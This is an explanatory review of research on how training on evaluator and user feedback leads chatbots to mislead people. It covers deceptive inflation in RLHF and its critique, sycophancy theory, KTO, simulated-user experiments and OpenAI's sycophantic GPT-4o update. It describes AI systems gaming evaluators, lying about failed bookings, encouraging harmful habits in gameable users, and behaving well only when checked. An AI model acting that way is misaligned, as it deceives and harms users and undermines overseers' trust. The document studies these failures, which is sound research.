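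Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the precision he wants and p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, he can find the threshold to within 5 percentage points from about 20 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, he needs about 200. If there are no uncertain cases, he can't find the threshold.

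The method can work even with some kinds of bad judgement. A doctor who ignores part of the patient's record will make worse decisions, but under certain conditions the observer can still recover her exact trade-off, sometimes without knowing in advance which part she ignores.

The doctor's uncertainty is useful because the observer knows how uncertain she ought to be. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probability of a heart attack for each set of symptoms. An evaluator who overlooks a security hole is also uncertain in a sense, but nobody has recorded how likely she was to notice it. A company could copy the doctor's situation more closely by telling evaluators the odds. For example, it could ask whether they would accept a faster program with a 5% chance of a serious bug. The answers would show how much they care about bugs, as long as they understood and believed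 the 5% figure.

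## Does training on evaluators' approval make models more misleading?

When people see only part of what a system did, the system can score well by making them overestimate the rest. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Hired evaluators who can see everything, such as a complete program and a way to run it, may still lack the time or skill to find the mistakes. Training that rewards whatever they approve may produce more of the mistakes they miss.

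### How approval favours convincing mistakes

Suppose evaluators judge a chatbot's programs by running two simple tests. A reward model fitted to their judgements will give high scores to programs that pass, including those with bugs the tests miss. Training then makes each passing program nine times as likely as before, relative to each failing one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
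| Correct | 30% | 54% |
| Wrong, but passes both tests | 20% | 36% |
| Wrong, and fails a test | 50% | 10% |

Training raises approval from 50% to 90%, and the chatbot does improve. But evaluators now accept 78% of its wrong programs (36 out of 46), up from 29% (20 out of 70), because training has mostly removed the mistakes they could catch. So we should expect a larger share of errors to get past evaluators even when training is useful. On problems the chatbot can't solve, all its programs are wrong, so training raises approval without making the programs any better.

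### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, a chatbot wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average. The chatbots were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are now several generations old.

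Wen and colleagues studied how training affects correctness and people's approval. Asking people during training would have cost too much, so they used three automatic rewards instead. For reading, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This rule agreed with evaluators (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

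The human study used 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. Wen and colleagues had dismissed recruits who were careless or simply agreed with the chatbot, so those who remained were probably better than typical evaluators. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each dataset without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They had 3 minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and 10 minutes for each program, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

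| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They weren't trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained chatbot's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

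The trained chatbots made different mistakes from the untrained ones. In the reading task, the untrained chatbot sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained one argued consistently for its choice and backed it with more convincing made-up evidence. In the programming task, the trained chatbot's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. One program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but all of the evaluator's own tests. The untrained chatbot's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its error was easy to find.

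### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this work but found serious faults in its code. They describe the faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The worst faults were in the reading task. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the chatbot. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and in 86 to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened one was not enough to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. So the chatbot usually had to guess, and the reward model could score only how good the guess sounded. Even before reinforcement learning, the chatbot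 chose answer B 88.5% of the time. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases. It also limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the chatbot reason before answering. With these changes, the reward still rose, but accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72% (or from 36% to 70%, according to their appendix).

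It's less clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues again left out the missing text but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but this test suggests that the model or the prompting also mattered. They also count a result as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. A chatbot that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance would still fit Wen and colleagues' description, and only another human study could show whether this chatbot became more persuasive.

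Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say it has happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training on hired evaluators' judgements.

### What survives the critique

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human judges often lack information too. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But it doesn't explain why the chatbot should be unable to read the story. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these limits. (A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it doesn't explain the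 omission.)

The critique gives no reason to doubt that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained chatbots than from the untrained ones. But we can learn little about normal training from the reading results, because no company would deliberately ask a chatbot about stories it can't see.

The programming result is better evidence. About two-thirds of the problems were complete, and the reward reproduced a real weakness of the evaluators, who ran too few tests. When Wen and colleagues trained chatbots on true correctness instead, correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less. If those runs used the same shortened inputs, which seems likely, the shortening can't explain the difference, and the flawed reward must have contributed. But only ten people judged the programs, the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049),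 and the reward was not learned from human comparisons. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, so we don't know how large the effect would be without the faults.

### When evaluators prefer agreement

Evaluators can also reward a false answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy. The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which studied human preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), that study found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

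A preference in the data doesn't have to make a trained chatbot more sycophantic, because evaluators reward accuracy too. Shapira and colleagues work out when it will. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let p be the probability that the starting chatbot agrees. As in the derivation of DPO, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ is the strength of the drift penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/τ) over the chatbot's agreeing answers, and M₀ the average over its correcting answers. Before rescaling, the agreeing answers have a total weight of pM₁ and the correcting ones (1 − p)M₀, so the trained chatbot agrees with probability

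p′ = pM₁ / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

Subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

Everything on the right is positive except possibly M₁ − M₀, so training makes the chatbot agree more often exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

For example, suppose that 62% of evaluators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward difference of 0.5. If the chatbot initially agrees 20% of the time, training with τ = 1 raises this to 29%, and training with τ = 0.25 raises it to 65%. A slight preference among evaluators can become the chatbot's usual behaviour if the drift penalty is weak. But if the chatbot almost never agreed with false claims before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and moderate training changes little.

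When the drift penalty is strong, only the average rewards matter, but when it is weak, a few answers with unusually high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a very charming one, scores 3. The agreeing answers are worse on average (0.3 against 1), and training with τ = 2 reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. Weakening the penalty to τ = 0.5 raises agreement to 58% because the charming answers become much more frequent. A company that tested its chatbot after light training could draw the wrong conclusion about heavier training.

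### From evaluators' bias to the reward

Shapira and colleagues also show that if evaluators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when a majority prefers the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth because it is so clear. The average log-odds are then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward.

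This bias favours whatever the user believes, so including equal numbers of users from both sides of an issue doesn't remove it, because evaluators can favour agreement with each. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because evaluators find agreement kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that shared mistakes have a stronger effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. That would be a reason to use independent evaluators, but the conjecture is untested in their work.

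The study tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, it instructed a chatbot to write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The study then generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

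This is good evidence about how reward affects behaviour, but weaker evidence about what evaluators prefer, because a reward model can score agreement higher through its own errors even if the people who trained it did not prefer agreement. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

In principle, a company could cancel the effect by subtracting τ × ln(M₁/M₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer to a false claim when that amount is positive. Shapira and colleagues prove that this keeps agreement at its starting rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the example with the 62% majority, the penalty is 0.5. But the company would need to reliably detect false claims and agreement with them, and a chatbot may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

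### Sycophancy before any comparisons

Sycophancy also has sources other than evaluators' comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The base models had learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trained them on example answers, and preference training followed.

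When a multiple-choice question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model became more likely to choose B. A professor's claim had a larger effect than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Training on approval can't have produced this deference, because the base models hadn't yet been trained on anybody's comparisons.

The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. In one test the user said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version dropped them more often than its base model. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least certain, and between 6% and 52% where they were most certain. When the user instead objected by naming a wrong answer, the later versions switched to it in 61% to 100%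 of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came before the question.

Much of the giving in started with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model. Among the Tülu 3 models, the supervised fine-tuned version gave in the most, and preference training made it more resistant. The OLMo 2 models gave in more after each stage of training. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, preference training can make a model give in more or less, but the formula doesn't explain what the models learned from example answers. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which giving in grew mainly during preference training, so the main source of the behavior probably depends on how a company trains its model.

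A count of changed answers can hide sycophancy. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than its original answer's lead over the alternative. Later training made these leads about 2 to 20 times larger, so the released models changed fewer answers when the claim came with the question, even though the claim moved them at least as much. The released models may also be harder to correct when they are wrong. Most results come from small models that answered with a single letter, so the findings may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

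### Selected and intended deception

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour in their experiment "unintended", meaning that the developers didn't intend it, which leaves open whether the chatbot did. Training can select misleading answers without any intent on the model's part, because it makes whatever evaluators accept more common. In the same way, some harmless flies evolved wasp-like stripes that mislead birds, because birds ate more of the flies that looked harmless. Intentional deception would require the model to represent an answer as false and give it because it expects someone to believe it.

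The evidence here is about which behaviour training selects for, not whether models intend to mislead. In the reading task, the chatbot usually had too little of the story to determine that its answer was wrong, so it was closer to bluffing than to lying. The models in Yao and colleagues' study did have relevant information, since they gave up answers they had just strongly favoured. But they could have done this because training taught them to treat an objection as a correction, without aiming to make the user believe something false.

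Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the chatbot's internal activity. In earlier work, a similar detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. On the chatbot trained for approval, their detector did little better than chance. The chatbot may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the detector may have missed one.

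This distinction affects the choice of remedy. If training has selected convincing mistakes, evaluators who can spot those mistakes will stop rewarding them, and further training should make them rarer. A model that intended to deceive could respond to the same evaluators by behaving well only when they could check its work.

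## What happens when users' own feedback is the training signal?

Companies can train a chatbot on ratings from its users, who judge answers to their own questions, as well as on ratings from hired evaluators, who judge answers to other people's. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that user ratings are attractive because they cost the company nothing, keep arriving without anyone organising them, and help it build a chatbot that customers enjoy and that adapts to each of them.

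Users are better judges than evaluators in one way, which is that they know their own situation. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister, for example, knows the sister. But she is also involved in the quarrel, and an answer that takes her side may please her more than a fair one. She sees only the conversation, so if the chatbot says it has booked a table for the reconciliation dinner, she can't tell whether it has. She also usually rates the answer when she reads it, before she has acted on it and seen the result.

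When the feedback comes from users, training can teach a chatbot to treat different people differently, because it has the conversation so far and perhaps stored notes from earlier ones. As Williams and colleagues point out, a chatbot usually has no information about the evaluator who will score its answer, so training on evaluators' scores can teach it only the tricks that work on evaluators in general.

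### Learning from a thumbs up

Users usually leave a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a single answer. Bradley–Terry training needs two answers to the same prompt, so it can't use these ratings directly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation for this kind of data. The method is based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Experiments with monetary gambles suggested that, for the median person, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

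For each rated answer, KTO calculates r, the same log-ratio of new to starting probability that DPO uses. It then subtracts a reference point z, the average log-ratio over all the answers the chatbot now gives. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the value of the answer is

σ(τ(r − z)) after a thumbs up, and σ(τ(z − r)) after a thumbs down.

Training adjusts the chatbot to raise the average value. Here τ sets how quickly the value levels off, which has much the same effect as the strength of the drift penalty in DPO. The reference point stops the chatbot from making progress in a blunt way. If it raises the probability of an approved answer only by drifting from its starting policy in general, z rises too and the value stays where it was. It has to learn what distinguishes the approved answers from the rest. (Calculating z exactly would be slow, so engineers estimate it by pairing prompts with answers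 to other prompts in the same batch.)

Despite its name, KTO doesn't include loss aversion by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues weight thumbs up and thumbs down equally when there are equal numbers of each. They found that KTO usually works best when approved answers count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as disapproved ones. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, each thumbs up would then get 10 to 15 times the weight of each thumbs down. KTO therefore takes mostly the reference point and the shape of the curve from psychology, and the original curve describes how people value money, not how they rate chatbots.

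The shape of σ matters because it gives some surprising labels little effect. A label's effect on the chatbot is proportional to the slope of σ, which is 0.25 when τ(r − z) is 0 but only 0.018 when τ(r − z) is −4. At −4, training has already made the answer much rarer, and a thumbs up for it has about 7% of the maximum effect. Under the logistic loss, the same label would have almost twice the effect of a label at 0. KTO can therefore ignore a label given by mistake, but, as Ethayarajh and colleagues accept, it can also ignore a correct label that the chatbot badly needs to learn from.

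KTO can also train a chatbot to strongly favour an answer that only a narrow majority of users approve of. Suppose a share p of users in the same situation approve of an answer. With equal weights, its average value is pσ + (1 − p)(1 − σ), where σ is short for σ(τ(r − z)). This rises with σ whenever p is more than one half. So if the reference point stays fixed, training pushes answers with 51% and 95% approval up as far as they will go, though it pushes the first more slowly. Ethayarajh and colleagues present a related result as a strength, because under DPO an answer that only a minority prefers can remain the most likely one if the chatbot strongly favoured it at the start. But with equal weights, a thumbs up and a thumbs down count the same, however much was at stake for the users who gave them.

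In the KTO experiments, single labels worked at least as well as comparisons. The researchers split a dataset of comparisons into approved and disapproved answers and trained a small model on it. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, KTO scored 53.5%, against 40.0% for DPO, which trains on comparisons. KTO still scored 50.0% when they kept only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. A company that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore has a workable training method, and the main question is what behavior training on those ratings rewards.

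### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users played by another language model, which rated every reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on these examples with one round of KTO and repeated the process with new users until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for the conversations, and no run used the same opening twice.

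There were four kinds of conversation, each lasting only one or two turns.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
| Bookings | Replies that didn't mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
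| Advice on a first risky step, such as trying a cigarette | Conversations in which they took the step and enjoyed it | Play down the risks so that they would take it |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, although it already agreed too readily with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medicine from work and selling it for gambling money. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

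The result doesn't seem to depend on one model or algorithm. Williams and colleagues found it in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An alternative method that trains only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly. A chatbot trained only to give risky advice also lied consistently about bookings, so some of the behaviour spread beyond the task used in training.

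They also asked trained chatbots to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The chatbots occasionally wrote that they were exploiting the user, but much more often they wrote that the harmful reply was good for the user. The team's blog post, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, describes a user whose notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. The training had never used a scratchpad, so it had not directly rewarded these arguments. However, the instructions strongly pushed the chatbot to justify its goals, and the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its reply.

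### Singling out the users who can be gamed

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning that a harmful reply could win the user's approval. This assumption is reasonable for bookings, because users can't see when a call to the booking tool fails, but not for therapy. Many people with a drinking problem would be angry with a therapist who told them to drink.

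A repeat of the therapy experiment mixed gameable users with others. The chatbot received notes describing each gameable user as gullible or too dependent on it, and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot had learned to give harmful advice selectively, as its responses to two versions of the same user show. In both versions, Mateo, a restaurant owner, sent the same message, confessing that he shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. When the notes about him described him as receptive to feedback about his anger, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to look for the causes. When they described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

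The blog post reports that gameable users suffered almost the same amount of harm whatever their share of the population. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs* suggests that the effect depends on the number of gameable examples rather than their proportion, just as a model can learn about Paris even though very little of its training text is about Paris. If so, a large company is at greater risk than a small one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of that would be 10 million.

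The number of examples matters, but the chatbot also has to recognise which users are gameable. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from any other user. The reply then raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A note that the user thinks the chatbot is infallible would be strong enough, but an ordinary message might not be.

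Follow-up experiments gave the chatbot weaker clues about which users were gameable. In one, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red were gameable. It learned this faster than it had from notes about gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone it has been told is gullible. In another, all users started with the same notes and message, so the chatbot had to judge by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to change with the proportion of gameable users, which was half in these experiments. The results therefore don't establish that a chatbot would find a 2% minority from subtle clues.

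### Safety data and filters

To reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from HH-RLHF and another safety dataset into every round of training. This had little effect, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

Adding safety data did make the chatbot look safer. On a standard sycophancy test, where higher scores are worse, the original chatbot scored 0.14. After therapy training with safety data, it scored 0.06, although it still encouraged users' harmful habits. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13 without any safety data. The test asks quiz questions and contains no notes about a gullible user, so it never triggers the harmful behaviour, and a company that relied on it would have approved both chatbots.

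The second remedy was to have another model read each conversation and filter the harmful ones out of the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version solved the problem.

The filter failed in two ways. For bookings and risky advice, it missed too much, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. It stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot trained without a filter invented the details of a pass and its price.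 The one trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a whole weekend. The user may well have been grateful for this advice, and had little way of discovering that the booking tool was broken.

For therapy and politics, the filter did remove most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs* proposes that it extrapolated from the conversations that remained. The five-point filter removed any conversation with a harm score above 2. If users consistently gave higher ratings to replies with a harm score of 1.8 than to replies with a harm score of 1.2, the remaining data would still teach the chatbot that more encouragement is better, but wouldn't teach it to stop at 2. This explanation is untested. If it is right, removing every harmful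 example isn't enough, and a company would also have to make sure that ratings don't rise with harm among the replies it considers harmless.

### What simulated users can and can't show

The users who gave ratings in these experiments were simulated, and their instructions determined what they would approve of. We therefore can't infer from the results how many real people would give a thumbs up to a chatbot that encouraged their gambling. Some of the settings were also artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took the risky step always enjoyed it.

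Their main reply is that the results hold even if only a few users are gameable. They think this is plausible because some people like validation, most people rate an answer before its harm appears, nobody sees everything a chatbot does, and a few users may reward bad behaviour on purpose. They add that repeatedly releasing a harmful chatbot to real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical.

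This reply works well for bookings, where users only have to be uninformed, not psychologically unusual. It is weaker for therapy, because the simulated gameable users all followed the same instructions and had notes that identified them, while real ones would be harder to recognise and would rate less consistently. But real ratings are voluntary, and the people most attached to a chatbot may leave more of them. If 2% of users are gameable and rate ten times as often as the rest, they supply about 17% of the ratings.

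Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' study of hired evaluators as evidence that the same thing happens with real people. They argue that the study gives a conservative estimate, since evaluators are harder to game than users. The study has since turned out to have serious faults, especially in its reading task, so it supports their claim less than they thought.

They also mention suggestive but weak evidence. The best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. But those platforms offered artificial companions, so they may have attracted more vulnerable people.

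### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Within six months, OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger experiment. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

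OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account, which is more detailed and more cautious, says that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

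A small change in the weights can have a large effect on how often a chatbot agrees with users. Suppose the primary reward scores an answer that agrees with the user 1 point below one that corrects them, while the reward from users' ratings scores it 1.5 points above. With weights of 70% and 30%, the agreeing answer scores 0.25 points lower overall. With equal weights, it scores 0.25 points higher. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, if the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training and τ is 0.25, it will agree about 8% of the time with the 70/30 weights and about 40% with equal weights. Neither account gives the real weights, so outsiders can't work out how much of the change came from users' ratings.

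OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI also compared the update with the existing model by giving it to a small number of users, who liked it. The company released the update because of the good evaluation results and the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

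The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training on these ratings makes a chatbot more agreeable because people reward agreement, a trial that counts the same ratings will show an improvement. The testers who had doubts were the only part of the process that didn't depend on what users liked or on a list of known problems.

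Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try new versions early. It also planned to change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' ratings, which it described in the later account as often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Both accounts describe the company's practice and plans in spring 2025, so they don't establish how it uses ratings now.

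The episode provides better evidence than the simulations do that real ratings can push a chatbot in this direction, since hundreds of millions of people used the product. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also observed flattery and bad encouragement in general, not the targeting of particular users.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

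Controlled experiments can separate the effects that OpenAI's update mixed together. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice, where sycophancy is hard to detect because there is often no fact to check. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

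Two experiments measured how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about one of these quarrels and imagined being the person who had asked. Some read a reply that took that person's side, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues had instructed either to be sycophantic or not to be. The table shows the effects of the sycophantic replies. The first two rows use scales from 1 to 7.

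| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. So a company that saw only the ratings would have chosen the chatbot that left people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. The effects held after Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. This complicates the distinction between gameable and non-gameable users, because ordinary people also rewarded answers that may not have been good for them. People may have been less willing to make peace because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often.

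In the live experiment, nobody heard the other side, so we can't say which participants were in the right. But the experiment assigned chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. The extra point of certainty therefore came from the chatbot rather than the facts of the quarrel. The drop in willingness to repair the relationship is harder to interpret, because the study measured what people intended just after the chat, not whether they apologised. The conflicts were also fairly minor by design.

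Another weakness of the first experiment is that its non-sycophantic reply told participants that the person they were imagining was wrong, so part of the difference may come from participants disliking criticism rather than enjoying agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of its studies add a third chatbot that questions the user's views. All the chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style, so a difference between the sycophantic and neutral ones should come from the agreement.

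That research found a harm that builds up over time and affects how people deal with one another. A thumbs up given during the conversation can't reflect that harm. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction might not capture it either, because someone who has come to find other people tiring may be more satisfied with the chatbot.

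## Can choosers be better informed before they choose?

A shopper who rates a chatbot straight after a chat doesn't yet know whether the television it recommended will do what she wants. One remedy is to let her see the result before she rates the chatbot. A company can also teach people how to compare options, give them an AI assistant that checks the facts, or pay for more careful judgements. These remedies change what choosers know or how they choose, without changing the learner's formula. Most of them also create a new way for someone, such as the assistant's builder, to influence the choice.

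### Judging in hindsight

Waiting for real consequences takes time, and a company would have to let people follow bad advice before it could hear their complaints. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the chatbot and decides what to do. A language model serving as a "world model" then generates what happens next, and an evaluator gives feedback only after that.

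Let s be the state of the world, such as what a television can do, and let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility she will get on average if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Liang and colleagues define two values:

- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the user believes possible, given z.
- Hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the world model considers possible.

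The chatbot can change z by what it tells her. Changing z affects the hindsight value only through what she does, but it affects the foresight value through both what she does and what she expects to happen. The chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by making her expect a better outcome.

Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution and is considering a television whose listing doesn't give the resolution. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. If she believes the probability of 8K is q, she expects 2q − 1 from buying. The true probability is 20%. An honest chatbot tells her so, so she doesn't buy it and expects 0. A dishonest one assures her that the television has 8K, which raises q to 95%, so she buys it and expects 0.9. If she rates the chatbots by what she expects, she rates the dishonest one higher.

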